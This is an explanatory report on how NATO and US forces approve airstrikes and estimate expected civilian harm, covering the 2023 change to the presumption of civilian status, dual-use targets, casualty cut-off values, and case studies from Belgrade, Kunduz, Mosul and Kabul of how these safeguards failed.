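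Lawyers also have to feel able to object. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He also abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to help limit harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that the changes to the legal leadership undermined oversight of combat operations. The dismissals might make a junior lawyer hesitate to tell a general to stop, though they don't prove that any particular legal review was weaker.

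The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies even after every approval is in place. NATO holds those carrying out the attack responsible for using the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. A pilot can rely on headquarters for much of the information about a target, but can't ignore children walking towards it. NATO writes that attackers "should" cancel or suspend in such cases, although the treaty article it cites, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, uses "shall". The United States has not ratified that protocol, but *Bridge Day and the Law of War* (2026) says the country accepts the basic duty to take precautions as customary law.

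Suspending an attack may mean only a short delay. If a bus stops beside the launcher, the attacking crew might be able to wait two minutes for it to leave. But somebody must still be watching the target, and the crew must still control the weapon. Once the crew has fired a missile that it can't redirect, it can't suspend the attack, even if it sees the bus.

Investigators need records of what people knew before they fired. NATO most wants staffs to document target development and approval of the prioritised list, but an unexpected launcher may never have gone through those stages in the usual way. NATO also keeps target folders as operational records, and component commands collect mission reports and cockpit video. Video can show what was in front of the camera, but not why the commander thought the evidence was good enough or what the lawyer advised. For fast attacks, a short, timestamped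 note of the commander's reasons and the lawyer's advice would be more useful than a complete folder compiled afterwards.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

When these checks leave staff unsure about an object, the outcome can depend on what they presume. In 2021, the United States entered a reservation rejecting NATO's presumption in favour of normally civilian objects. The reservation matched the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* at the time, which had denied since 2015 that customary law contained any such presumption. The manual also ruled out attacks on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds, however.

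The US Department of Defense reversed its position on 31 July 2023. US commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Department also added a section on practical steps for verifying targets. It insisted that the law still allows commanders to act quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they know, including in high-intensity wars.

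As written, the US presumption is now broader than NATO's. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), military law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out that Additional Protocol I applies its presumption only in cases of doubt and, for objects, only to those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. They argue that this leaves out transport and communications facilities, so the presumption might not cover a railway bridge used by both commuters and troop trains. The US presumption does not exclude such facilities.

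Some allies have also narrowed the treaty's rule. Nasu and Watts note that Britain applies it only where there is "substantial doubt", while Norway, under its manual, weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

The main arguments against the presumption are that soldiers may hesitate when hesitation could kill them, and that fighters who hide among civilians could exploit it. The Department itself made the second argument before 2023. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, a lawyer who has advised on targets also objects that some doubt almost always exists, but the Department doesn't specify how much certainty it takes to overcome the presumption. The Department explains in a footnote to the revised manual that the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. That keeps the rule workable for a soldier under fire, but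 it doesn't settle how much certainty is required.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the revision changed. Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, wrote that the presumption already reflected US practice. The second part of the *Practical Concerns* article disputes his evidence. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) thought the changes to the Department's interpretation of the law were significant but created confusion about how to apply them.

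The presumption probably adds little when a commander actually insists on reasonable certainty, because that standard already requires evidence that the target is military. It matters more when the commander sets a low standard of identification. If analysts know almost nothing about a warehouse, the presumption makes their ignorance a reason not to attack it.

The 2023 wording still appears to be the US position. *Bridge Day and the Law of War* described the manual as governing US forces in April 2026, and there is no sign of a later revision restoring the old rule. The United States cited the manual as updated in December 2016 in its reservations to NATO's doctrine, so its objection to the presumption no longer matches the Department's guidance, even if Washington has never formally withdrawn that objection. The change may not be permanent, since the Department could revise the manual again.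 In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the Department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, also cautioned that the manual does not necessarily represent the views of the whole US government.

### A command post in a hospital

The other disagreement is about protected buildings that the enemy uses for military purposes while they still serve their original function. NATO allows an attack on a church that the enemy uses only to store weapons, or on an empty hospital that has become a command post. If the hospital is still treating patients, NATO classifies it as "dual use" but says it keeps its protected status.

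The United States objected that an object is either a military objective or it isn't. In its view, the hospital loses its protected status because of the military use, even if doctors are still working there. Otherwise an enemy could shield a command post by keeping a ward open. Germany objected to a related passage, in which NATO had written that a dual-use facility "may, or may not, be" a valid military objective. Germany argued that such a facility is one by definition.

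The American worry about shielding is reasonable, but the reservation leaves out an important step. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind the United States, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if it is used for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning is ignored. Any attack must also be proportionate, counting patients and staff as civilians at risk. NATO's test is stricter, which is allowed as policy, but commanders would find it clearer if NATO labelled it as policy.

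The term "dual use" is more problematic when officials apply it to whole categories of infrastructure. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said in a television interview that any infrastructure used to move military hardware was "absolutely a legitimate target". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* calls this only partly correct, because military use is one of several factors that determine whether an attack is lawful.

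The United States had threatened Iranian power plants and bridges, and it destroyed a bridge at Karaj on 2 April. Articles of War's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* reports that former senior US military lawyers argued that particular parts of the infrastructure might qualify as military objectives case by case, but that attacking all of it would be clearly illegal. *Bridge Day and the Law of War* similarly criticizes a post that described potential targets by category without identifying any military use.

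### If every strike is checked, what does advance approval change?

Even when a class of targets has been approved in advance, staff still have to identify the launcher, check the lists, consult a lawyer and estimate the harm. The legal test is the same, but advance approval can put a different person in charge of applying it, with less time and a narrower question to answer.

A strike on a drone base in a fishing harbour needs the Council's approval if the base is outside the approved target sets, whereas a component command may be able to approve an attack on an air-defence missile by itself. For air support to troops in close contact with the enemy, NATO lets the supported commander delegate engagement authority for specific attacks to the controller who directs the aircraft, so fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

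According to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, the Trump administration lowered the level of approval required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target (Allam 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

Advance approval also saves time. Most mobile launchers would be gone before a two-week review like those in the Kosovo war was finished. Staff can use the saved time to study the vehicle, but they may instead attack sooner.

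Once authorities have approved a class of targets, staff may concentrate on showing that an object belongs to the class and spend less time checking what the object is doing. This risk is fairly small with submarines, fighter aircraft and ammunition depots, which NATO considers almost always to be military targets. It is much larger with airports and electrical systems, which may serve civilians, the military or both. General Craddock's guidance on Afghan drug traffickers would have let membership of a category replace evidence about each person.

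For mixed classes like these, the identification criteria should require evidence of what the particular person or object is doing.

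## How is expected civilian harm estimated, and who may accept it?

NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage, so it uses the American one. An analyst draws a circle around the target and looks for homes, schools and other protected places inside it. If there are any, planners look for a weapon or a way of attacking that makes the circle small enough to leave them out. The analyst normally estimates a number of casualties only if that fails.

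The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), version B of the US instruction. An earlier version (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) had the same five levels of analysis. A syllabus for an analysts' course (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites version E, dated July 2024. That version isn't public, so some of the rules below may have changed.

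The 2015 edition boils the method down to five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties are likely?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does someone more senior have to decide?

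### The five levels

The size of the circle depends on how far the weapon's effects reach and how far the weapon might miss. Specialists estimate the likely miss from two errors. The first is the distance from the aim point within which 90 per cent of the weapons should land. The second is the distance from the recorded coordinates within which the target should be 90 per cent of the time. They square both errors, add the squares and take the square root, so errors of 6 and 8 metres make a total error of 10 metres.

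At the first four levels, the estimate is "low" if nothing protected is inside the circle, and the analyst can normally stop. If something is inside, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level.

| Level | Question | Main data | What a low estimate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Could almost any conventional US weapon harm something protected? | Target outline, recent images, no-strike list, one very large radius | Almost any conventional weapon |
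| 2. General analysis | Could a guided weapon do so? | The largest radius for guided weapons with one warhead, and another for cluster weapons | Guided weapons of the type analysed |
| 3. Weaponeering | Could this particular warhead do so? | Radius for the warhead and fuze; for unguided weapons, also the aircraft or gun | That weapon, sometimes with a delayed fuze |
| 4. Refined analysis | Would the blast damage nearby buildings? | Distance to each building and how it is built | That warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target |
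| 5. Casualty analysis | How many civilian casualties are likely? | Floor area, population density, casualty factor | An attack at the times when the estimate is within the limit |

Level 1 involves the most work. The analyst confirms that the target has been identified and is valid, then checks whether it is dual-use, meaning it also serves civilians, and whether an attack could release something toxic or start an uncontrollable fire. If the newest images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. A dual-use target always goes to Level 5, even if nothing else is nearby, because there may be civilians inside it.

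A low estimate still leaves some risk. For the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the radius at which a person standing unprotected in the open has a less than 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors and instead use the radius at which blast has a less than 1 per cent chance of causing partial structural damage. If there is a playground inside the Level 3 circle, the analyst therefore goes straight to Level 5, because the children would be outdoors.

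The first four levels yield no casualty figure because they measure distances instead of counting people. Counting people takes more intelligence, and that effort would be wasted if a smaller bomb solved the problem. Each level also tends to add more restrictions, which can make the attack more likely to fail or expose the aircrew to more danger.

### A worked example

Suppose enemy commanders use a detached house as their headquarters, and no civilians live there. A three-storey block of flats stands 60 feet from the aim point, with its long side facing the house. Each floor is 100 feet by 50, so the block has 15,000 square feet of floor space. Planners propose a guided bomb that would explode inside the house and has a Level 4 radius of 100 feet. All these numbers are invented, because the instruction doesn't include the real radii and its population table is blank.

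The circle covers about 70 per cent of the block, or 10,500 square feet of floor. The Level 4 estimate is therefore high, and the analyst goes on to the Level 5 formula:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of their building is within half the radius, and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half. The flats are 60 feet away and half the radius is 50 feet, so the factor is 0.25.

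If there are two people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 10.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 5.25, which the analyst rounds up to 6. If there are eight at night, it is 10.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 21. The next table compares this bomb with a larger and a smaller one, assuming that an estimate above 10 casualties needs higher approval.

| Bomb | Level 4 radius | Share of flats affected | Casualty factor | Day | Night | Result |
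|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55 feet | None | – | No figure | No figure | Low at Level 4 |
| Medium | 100 feet | 70% | 0.25 | 6 | 21 | Low at Level 5, by day only |
| Large | 130 feet | 100% | 1.0 | 30 | 120 | High at Level 5 |

The large bomb's radius is 30 per cent bigger than the medium one's, but its night estimate is almost six times higher. Most of the increase comes from the casualty factor, which is four times higher within half the bomb's radius. For the large bomb, that distance is 65 feet, which reaches the flats. Real danger doesn't change so abruptly, so an estimate deserves some suspicion when a building is close to the halfway point.

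Planners could also move the aim point 15 feet further from the flats, which would reduce the medium bomb's night estimate from 21 to 12. The small bomb requires no casualty calculation, but it is only useful if it would still destroy the headquarters.

### Faster estimates for moving targets

The same test applies to a mobile launcher, but it uses the launcher's distance from protected objects when the weapon explodes. Analysts can draw circles around the buildings along the launcher's likely route and advise the crew to attack only when it is outside them.

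When time is short, an aircrew, a forward observer or the controller directing the aircraft may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs say this is a degraded form of the method and can increase the risk. They want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain and don't normally allow Level 4 analysis in the field.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that the weapon works as designed, so it doesn't account for guidance failures. It also doesn't account for people whose presence nobody could reasonably predict, such as a family driving past. Weapons may have a wider effect on flat, open ground than the tables indicate. Analysts don't have to make an estimate for tank guns or for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, although the law of war still applies to the use of these weapons.

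The estimate of civilian harm also excludes secondary explosions. In March 2017 a US aircraft dropped one bomb on a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. Defense Daily reports that, according to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The commander who approved the attack had no warning about the explosives. He also didn't know civilians were inside, and the number of civilians present is the most important input to the estimate.

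The method's most serious omission is the risk that the target has been misidentified. It counts civilians near the target, but counts those inside only if the analyst knows that the target is dual-use or that the enemy is using them as human shields. If staff mistake a farmhouse for a headquarters and the nearest neighbour is a mile away, the farmhouse could pass at Level 1 as suitable for almost any bomb, even with a family of eight inside. The analyst has to confirm that somebody identified the target, but isn't responsible for the identification.

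In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If so, a low collateral damage estimate offers little reassurance about the most common cause of these incidents.

The population figures can be poor too. Marc Garlasco, who ran high-value targeting at the Pentagon when the Iraq war began in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures. He also said the Pentagon didn't compare its estimates with the number of people who died, partly because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. The Pentagon replied that civilian casualties have too many causes to isolate how well one estimating tool works. Larry Lewis, who worked on a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said predicted and actual results differ.

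Lewis has the better argument. The Pentagon may not be able to say why a particular estimate was wrong, but it could investigate a sample of strikes to find out whether its estimates are too low on average. It might also find that some are too high. Correcting those would give commanders more freedom to attack, as Defense Daily reported in another article.

### Who may accept the harm

Under the 2015 US instruction, the President or the Secretary of Defense sets the limits for an operation, normally in the rules of engagement. If they don't, the combatant commander may set them. The main limit was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the highest casualty estimate that a commander could accept without referring the attack to a higher authority.

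If the estimate is within the cut-off by day but not at night, the result is "5 Low", restricted to daytime attacks. Analysts can also make a separate estimate for an occasional event, such as a religious festival. If every estimate is above the cut-off, the result is "5 High", and the attack needs approval from the Secretary or the President through the sensitive-target process, unless they have delegated that authority. A target with a low estimate can still be sensitive for another reason, for instance if the blast might cross a border.

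In a NATO operation, SHAPE supplies the permitted level of collateral damage and a casualty figure approved by the North Atlantic Council. The joint force commander can delegate lower levels of authority to the component commands, as in the sample matrix for time-sensitive targets. If an attack exceeds an officer's level, the decision goes to whoever has enough authority.

NATO may also ask a partner country hosting an operation for the highest casualty estimate it will accept for any one attack on its territory.

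NATO describes its casualty figure as a "notification threshold", but notes that some nations have a fixed limit they must stay within. If the figure is 10 and the estimate is 12, the officer has to tell a higher authority, which may allow the attack, but aircraft from a country with a fixed limit of 10 can't take part.

### From a limit of 30 to no fixed number

NATO used a casualty limit of 20 for some targets in Kosovo, but Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that commanders didn't really discuss such limits before September 2001. His account can't be true of every commander, but he was closely involved in the episode that he believes led to the cut-off value.

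On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A lawyer at Central Command objected that four people near him might be civilians. Gersten's team thought they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away. According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on limits in advance, so that a general with a limit of six civilians could attack when four were present without arguing with a lawyer.

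Gersten was on one side of that argument, so his account needs some caution. If he is right, though, the number was partly meant to make attacks easier to approve.

Garlasco told Salon (*When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?*, 2007) that in Iraq in 2003, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush had to personally approve any airstrike expected to kill 30 or more civilians. Neither had to be told about strikes with lower estimates.

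The limit for the later years of the war in Afghanistan is harder to establish. AlterNet's *Why Do Airstrikes in Afghanistan Keep Killing Exactly 30 People?* (2009) used Garlasco's number to explain reported Afghan death tolls, but Garlasco was describing Iraq. Gersten recalled that the limit depended on the target and was 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander.

Better data on civilian casualties may have mattered more in Afghanistan than any casualty cut-off. InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that when the NATO force's commander asked for civilian casualty figures in 2007, nobody was counting them. Civilian deaths from airstrikes fell by 70 per cent within two years of changes based on the new data.

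In the war against ISIS, the value for most targets was zero during much of the Obama administration. Defense Daily dates the relaxation of the rules to the end of 2016, but Military Times was already reporting a greater tolerance for civilian casualties in April 2016. Commanders could still seek exceptions to the zero value. Gersten, a deputy commander of the task force, sometimes called General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, at night to ask for a value of 15, and said that Austin agreed every time.

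The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, and a spokesman later said it had been neither effective nor useful. Version C of the instruction removed it from the method. NATO has adopted version C, but its 2021 doctrine still mentioned the term as one that some nations use.

No other single number publicly replaced it. Garlasco said the military had moved on to "civilian harm mitigation", which includes training, tracking and investigating casualties, and making amends. The Pentagon set out its policy in an instruction in December 2023. Military Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) traces the instruction to reviews of a 2019 strike in Baghouz, Syria, and of the battle for Raqqa.

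This work could prevent more deaths than a cut-off value did, because it also covers the periods before and after an attack. But an officer whose estimate is 21 civilian casualties still needs to know whether to refer the decision to a superior. A commander's orders may set a threshold for this, but the public can't check whether they do.

### Does a threshold become an allowance?

The argument for a numerical cut-off is that it prompts discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for that conversation. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued in the same Defense Daily article that commanders who rely on air power are too far from the people below to do without such checks. He also said that civilian harm falls when the cut-off is low. This is plausible, but commanders may also set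 low cut-offs in campaigns with less urban fighting, which would reduce the harm anyway.

AlterNet argued that the threshold of 30 in effect treated smaller death tolls as too few to matter politically. Garlasco's description gives this some support, since leaders didn't need to know about attacks below the threshold. A limit on each attack also does not cap the total. If commanders approve 20 attacks with an estimate of 10 casualties each, they expect 200 casualties without exceeding a limit of 10 per attack.

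A fixed limit may also tempt staff to adjust an estimate to stay within it. The Joint Chiefs let analysts base the calculation on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and the choice can change the result. Analysts must be consistent and tell the commander what they assumed. A commander who sees an estimate of 10 against a limit of 10 should ask what it would have been if analysts had used the other building.

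Referring a strike to a superior helps only if the superior decides well. A former official told BuzzFeed News (*This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*) that in Syria, a higher expected toll required a more senior commander's approval. If Austin really approved every one of Gersten's requests, the extra call may have added little scrutiny, or Gersten may have called only when he had a very strong case.

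Some officers think the limits were too strict. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, correctly argued that a value of zero went far beyond what the law requires. He also thought, as did the former combat pilot who wrote in The Washington Times, that caution had prolonged the war against ISIS.

Under the doctrine, commanders should never decide whether to accept expected civilian harm on the estimate alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts not to present an estimate as a precise casualty count, and tell commanders to weigh it alongside the law, the mission and the risk to their own forces. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise calls the estimation method a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

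The estimate alone doesn't determine whether an attack goes ahead. The Joint Chiefs don't want a high estimate to be the only reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target, and NATO requires the commander to judge proportionality for every target, even when the estimate is within the approved level.

A daytime attack on the headquarters with the medium bomb would cause an estimated 6 civilian casualties, below the limit of 10. Those casualties may still be excessive if the officers inside have already sent their radios away and are packing to leave.

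## How well have these safeguards worked?

Most studies of US airstrikes suggest that planned strikes harm civilians less often than unplanned ones, but they provide much weaker evidence about why. Planned targets go through more checks, but they also tend to be easier targets, and some of the studies rely on official counts that miss many deaths.

### Planned and unplanned strikes

Human Rights Watch sent researchers to Iraq in spring 2003, soon after US-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein. They examined bomb sites, interviewed survivors and medical staff, and published their findings that December in *Off Target*. The team included Marc Garlasco, who had just left the Pentagon.

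Many of the civilian casualties the researchers traced to the air war came from attacks on Iraqi leaders. The United States launched 50 of these attacks and did not kill the intended person in any of them. The researchers investigated four, which had killed 42 civilians. In one, on 5 April, aircraft bombed houses in Basra in an attempt to kill Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as Chemical Ali. He survived, but the bombs killed 17 civilians.

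The leaders were typical time-sensitive targets. Intelligence staff often traced them through their satellite phones, which gave a location only to within a radius of about 100 metres, an area of more than three hectares that could hold dozens of city houses. A guided bomb could hit the chosen house precisely, but nobody could be sure it was the right house. Approval from Rumsfeld or Bush could not solve this problem, because they had no better information about which house the phone was in.

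Leadership strikes are a poor guide to other unplanned strikes, because commanders may take more risks to kill a head of state than to destroy a lorry. Human Rights Watch also had no access to the intelligence behind each attack.

"Troops in Contact", a 2008 Human Rights Watch study, compared planned and fast airstrikes in Afghanistan. Its title refers to ground troops who are fighting the enemy and may call for air support. Using its own interviews and other reports, Human Rights Watch counted at least 116 civilians killed by US and NATO airstrikes in 2006 and at least 321 in 2007. It knew of only one planned strike in each year that had caused civilian casualties. Heavy civilian losses almost always came from fast strikes, often in support of troops under attack.

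The study's explanation, that emergencies leave no time for the usual checks, is convincing. The pilot may have to rely on directions from a soldier under fire, while the insurgents retreat into houses where families are sheltering.

The number of planned strikes, though, determines whether two harmful ones in two years is a good record. Two out of 1,000 would be excellent, but two out of 20 would mean that one in ten harmed civilians.

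The Joint Civilian Casualty Study (2010) used military records and interviews to examine the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. General David Petraeus commissioned it, and Sarah Sewall, a Harvard academic, led it with Larry Lewis. They found that mistaken identity was a leading cause, and Lewis has since written that they saw no clear sign that greater restraint had put troops in more danger. The full study remains classified, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate separate rates for planned and unplanned strikes. The records also cover only reported incidents.

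The most favourable figure comes from Gregory McNeal, a law professor. In *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014), he cited military data showing that fewer than 1 per cent of pre-planned strikes that followed the US estimation method caused collateral damage. He attributed about 70 per cent of those cases to failed identification, 22 per cent to weapons that malfunctioned and 8 per cent to a deliberate decision to accept the harm. The 70 per cent figure is consistent with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's view that misidentified targets cause most such incidents.

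Longer observation does not always reduce civilian casualties. Drones can watch a target for far longer than a fighter jet can. In 2013 Lewis reported, from classified data covering a year of the Afghan war, that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Lewis thought better training for drone crews might reduce the difference, although the drones may have had harder targets.

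### Easier targets and harder ones

Every comparison above is affected by the different circumstances in which planned and unplanned strikes occur. Staffs planning an attack on an isolated depot can wait for the workers to go home, but they have far less choice when insurgents ambush a patrol beside a village. Unplanned strikes could therefore look more dangerous to civilians even if planning made no difference.

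The invented figures below show how large this effect could be if any strike, planned or unplanned, had a 1 per cent chance of harming civilians at an isolated site and a 10 per cent chance in a village.

| | Strikes on isolated sites | Strikes in villages | Strikes that harm civilians | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 planned strikes | 900 | 100 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 unplanned strikes | 200 | 800 | 2 + 80 = 82 | 8.2% |

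The unplanned strikes look more than four times as dangerous, and the whole difference comes from where they happened.

No public study meets all the requirements of a fair test, which would compare planned and unplanned strikes in the same kind of place, with similar weapons and similar pressure on the troops. The test would also have to include planned attacks that staffs cancelled because of the risk to civilians, since those cancellations are a benefit of planning but leave no strike to count.

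A change of orders in Afghanistan offers some indirect evidence that commanders can reduce the harm from unplanned strikes by giving troops another option. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told his forces to limit airstrikes on houses, even if that sometimes meant withdrawing from a fight. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 359 civilian deaths from airstrikes in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although the war intensified and total civilian deaths rose. Other things also changed, including the number of ground troops, so the orders may not explain the whole fall.

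### Who counts the dead?

A low casualty rate is reliable only if the search for casualties was thorough. In 2021 Azmat Khan of the New York Times published *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, based on 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. She obtained the assessments through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, and visited many of the sites.

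The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. According to the records, its investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The files listed misidentification as the cause of only about 4 per cent of the incidents. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured.

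In July 2016, for example, US forces bombed what they believed were ISIS staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families had taken refuge from the fighting, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

Khan's sites were not a random sample, and witnesses in areas ISIS had controlled might have been unaware of some fighters or unwilling to disclose them. Because she started from casualty reports, her review also cannot show what share of all strikes harmed civilians.

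Khan and Anand Gopal had tried to measure that earlier for *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine article. They visited the sites of 103 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. They put this at 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which implies an official rate of about 0.65 per cent. McNeal's figure of less than 1 per cent covers only planned strikes in other wars, so it could still be correct. But the coalition's rate was also below 1 per cent and was apparently far too low.

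Planned strikes may be especially prone to undercounting civilian deaths. If a target folder describes a family home as an enemy headquarters, staff have a reason to record the people who die there as enemies. In September 2015 the coalition carried out a planned attack on what it thought was an ISIS car-bomb facility in Mosul. The building was the home of Basim Razzo, and the bombs killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the attack online as a success.

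The military can also reject a survivor's claim. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 helicopter attack on a vehicle near Barisha, Syria, that killed two farm labourers and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released that review's results.

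Official totals also depend on which operations the Pentagon includes. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but that this count excluded everyone who died in the attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Individual strikes show more clearly than the studies' failure counts how a mistake gets past the checks. On 7 May 1999 a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three people. Planners had meant to hit a military supply agency about 300 metres away.

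George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress that July. CIA officers had the supply agency's street address but no reliable map that showed the building. They estimated its position from house numbers on nearby parallel streets, which led them to the embassy instead. Tenet called this method unsuitable for aiming bombs.

The check on the target's location failed first. The no-strike check should have caught the mistake, but the databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Later reviewers confirmed that the coordinates matched the building in the folder but did not ask whether it was the right building. One intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues in Europe, but his warning did not stop the mission.

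Tenet testified that this was the only target the CIA had nominated during the war. The CIA normally helps check other people's targets, but it had prepared the folder for this one, so the review lost one of its likeliest outside critics. China never accepted that the attack was an accident. Tenet's account is detailed and plausible, but it came from the head of the agency that made the mistake.

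### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. The attack killed 42 people. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

According to the US investigation, which Central Command released in April 2016, the crew had taken off early to help troops in contact. They left without a normal briefing or a copy of the no-strike list, and their communications equipment then failed. Their intended target was a government building that the Taliban had captured. The crew had moved away from the city because they feared a missile attack, and when they entered the building's coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an empty field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the verbal description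 and chose the hospital.

The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates were on it. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack. The headquarters staff took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, by which time the gunship had stopped firing.

The positive identification was wrong, and the list check failed even though the list was correct. The military disciplined 16 people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF asked for an independent investigation but did not get one.

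### Al-Jadida, Mosul, 2017

The bombing of two ISIS snipers in Mosul's al-Jadida district on 17 March 2017 exposed a different gap in the safeguards. Central Command's investigators concluded that 105 civilians had died, and could not establish what had happened to another 36 people. They calculated that the 500-pound bomb alone would have damaged only a small part of the building and blamed ISIS explosives for the rest of the damage, though some residents disputed that.

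The check for civilians failed. Bad weather had interrupted surveillance for two days before the attack, so the coalition had not seen families going into the building to shelter.

The previous December, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's commander, had given officers advising Iraqi troops more authority to call in strikes without going through the headquarters in Baghdad. Critics blamed this delegation for the deaths, a view the investigators' account only partly supports. A general in Baghdad would have had the same gap in the video and would not have known about the explosives either. But he might have been more willing to ask what had happened during those two days, or whether killing two snipers justified bombing a building that nobody had been watching. Amnesty International argued that the coalition should have expected civilians in such a crowded part of the city.

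### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after an ISIS suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were watching for another attack. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours, saw men loading it with what they thought were explosives, and destroyed it with a missile.

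The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published evidence of what Ahmadi had done that day.

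Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying out the procedures and poor communication. Once staff believed the car belonged to ISIS, they interpreted ordinary errands as preparation for an attack. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss at the time.

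Positive identification failed here even though the team had enough video. Said recommended adding people to strike cells whose job is to challenge what everyone else believes. That is a sensible response, because the team misinterpreted the errands it watched and might have done the same with another hour of video.

### The girls' school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, Hormozgan province, Iran. At least 156 civilians died, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). A special rapporteur reported to the UN Human Rights Council (2026) that the attack happened during the school day. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

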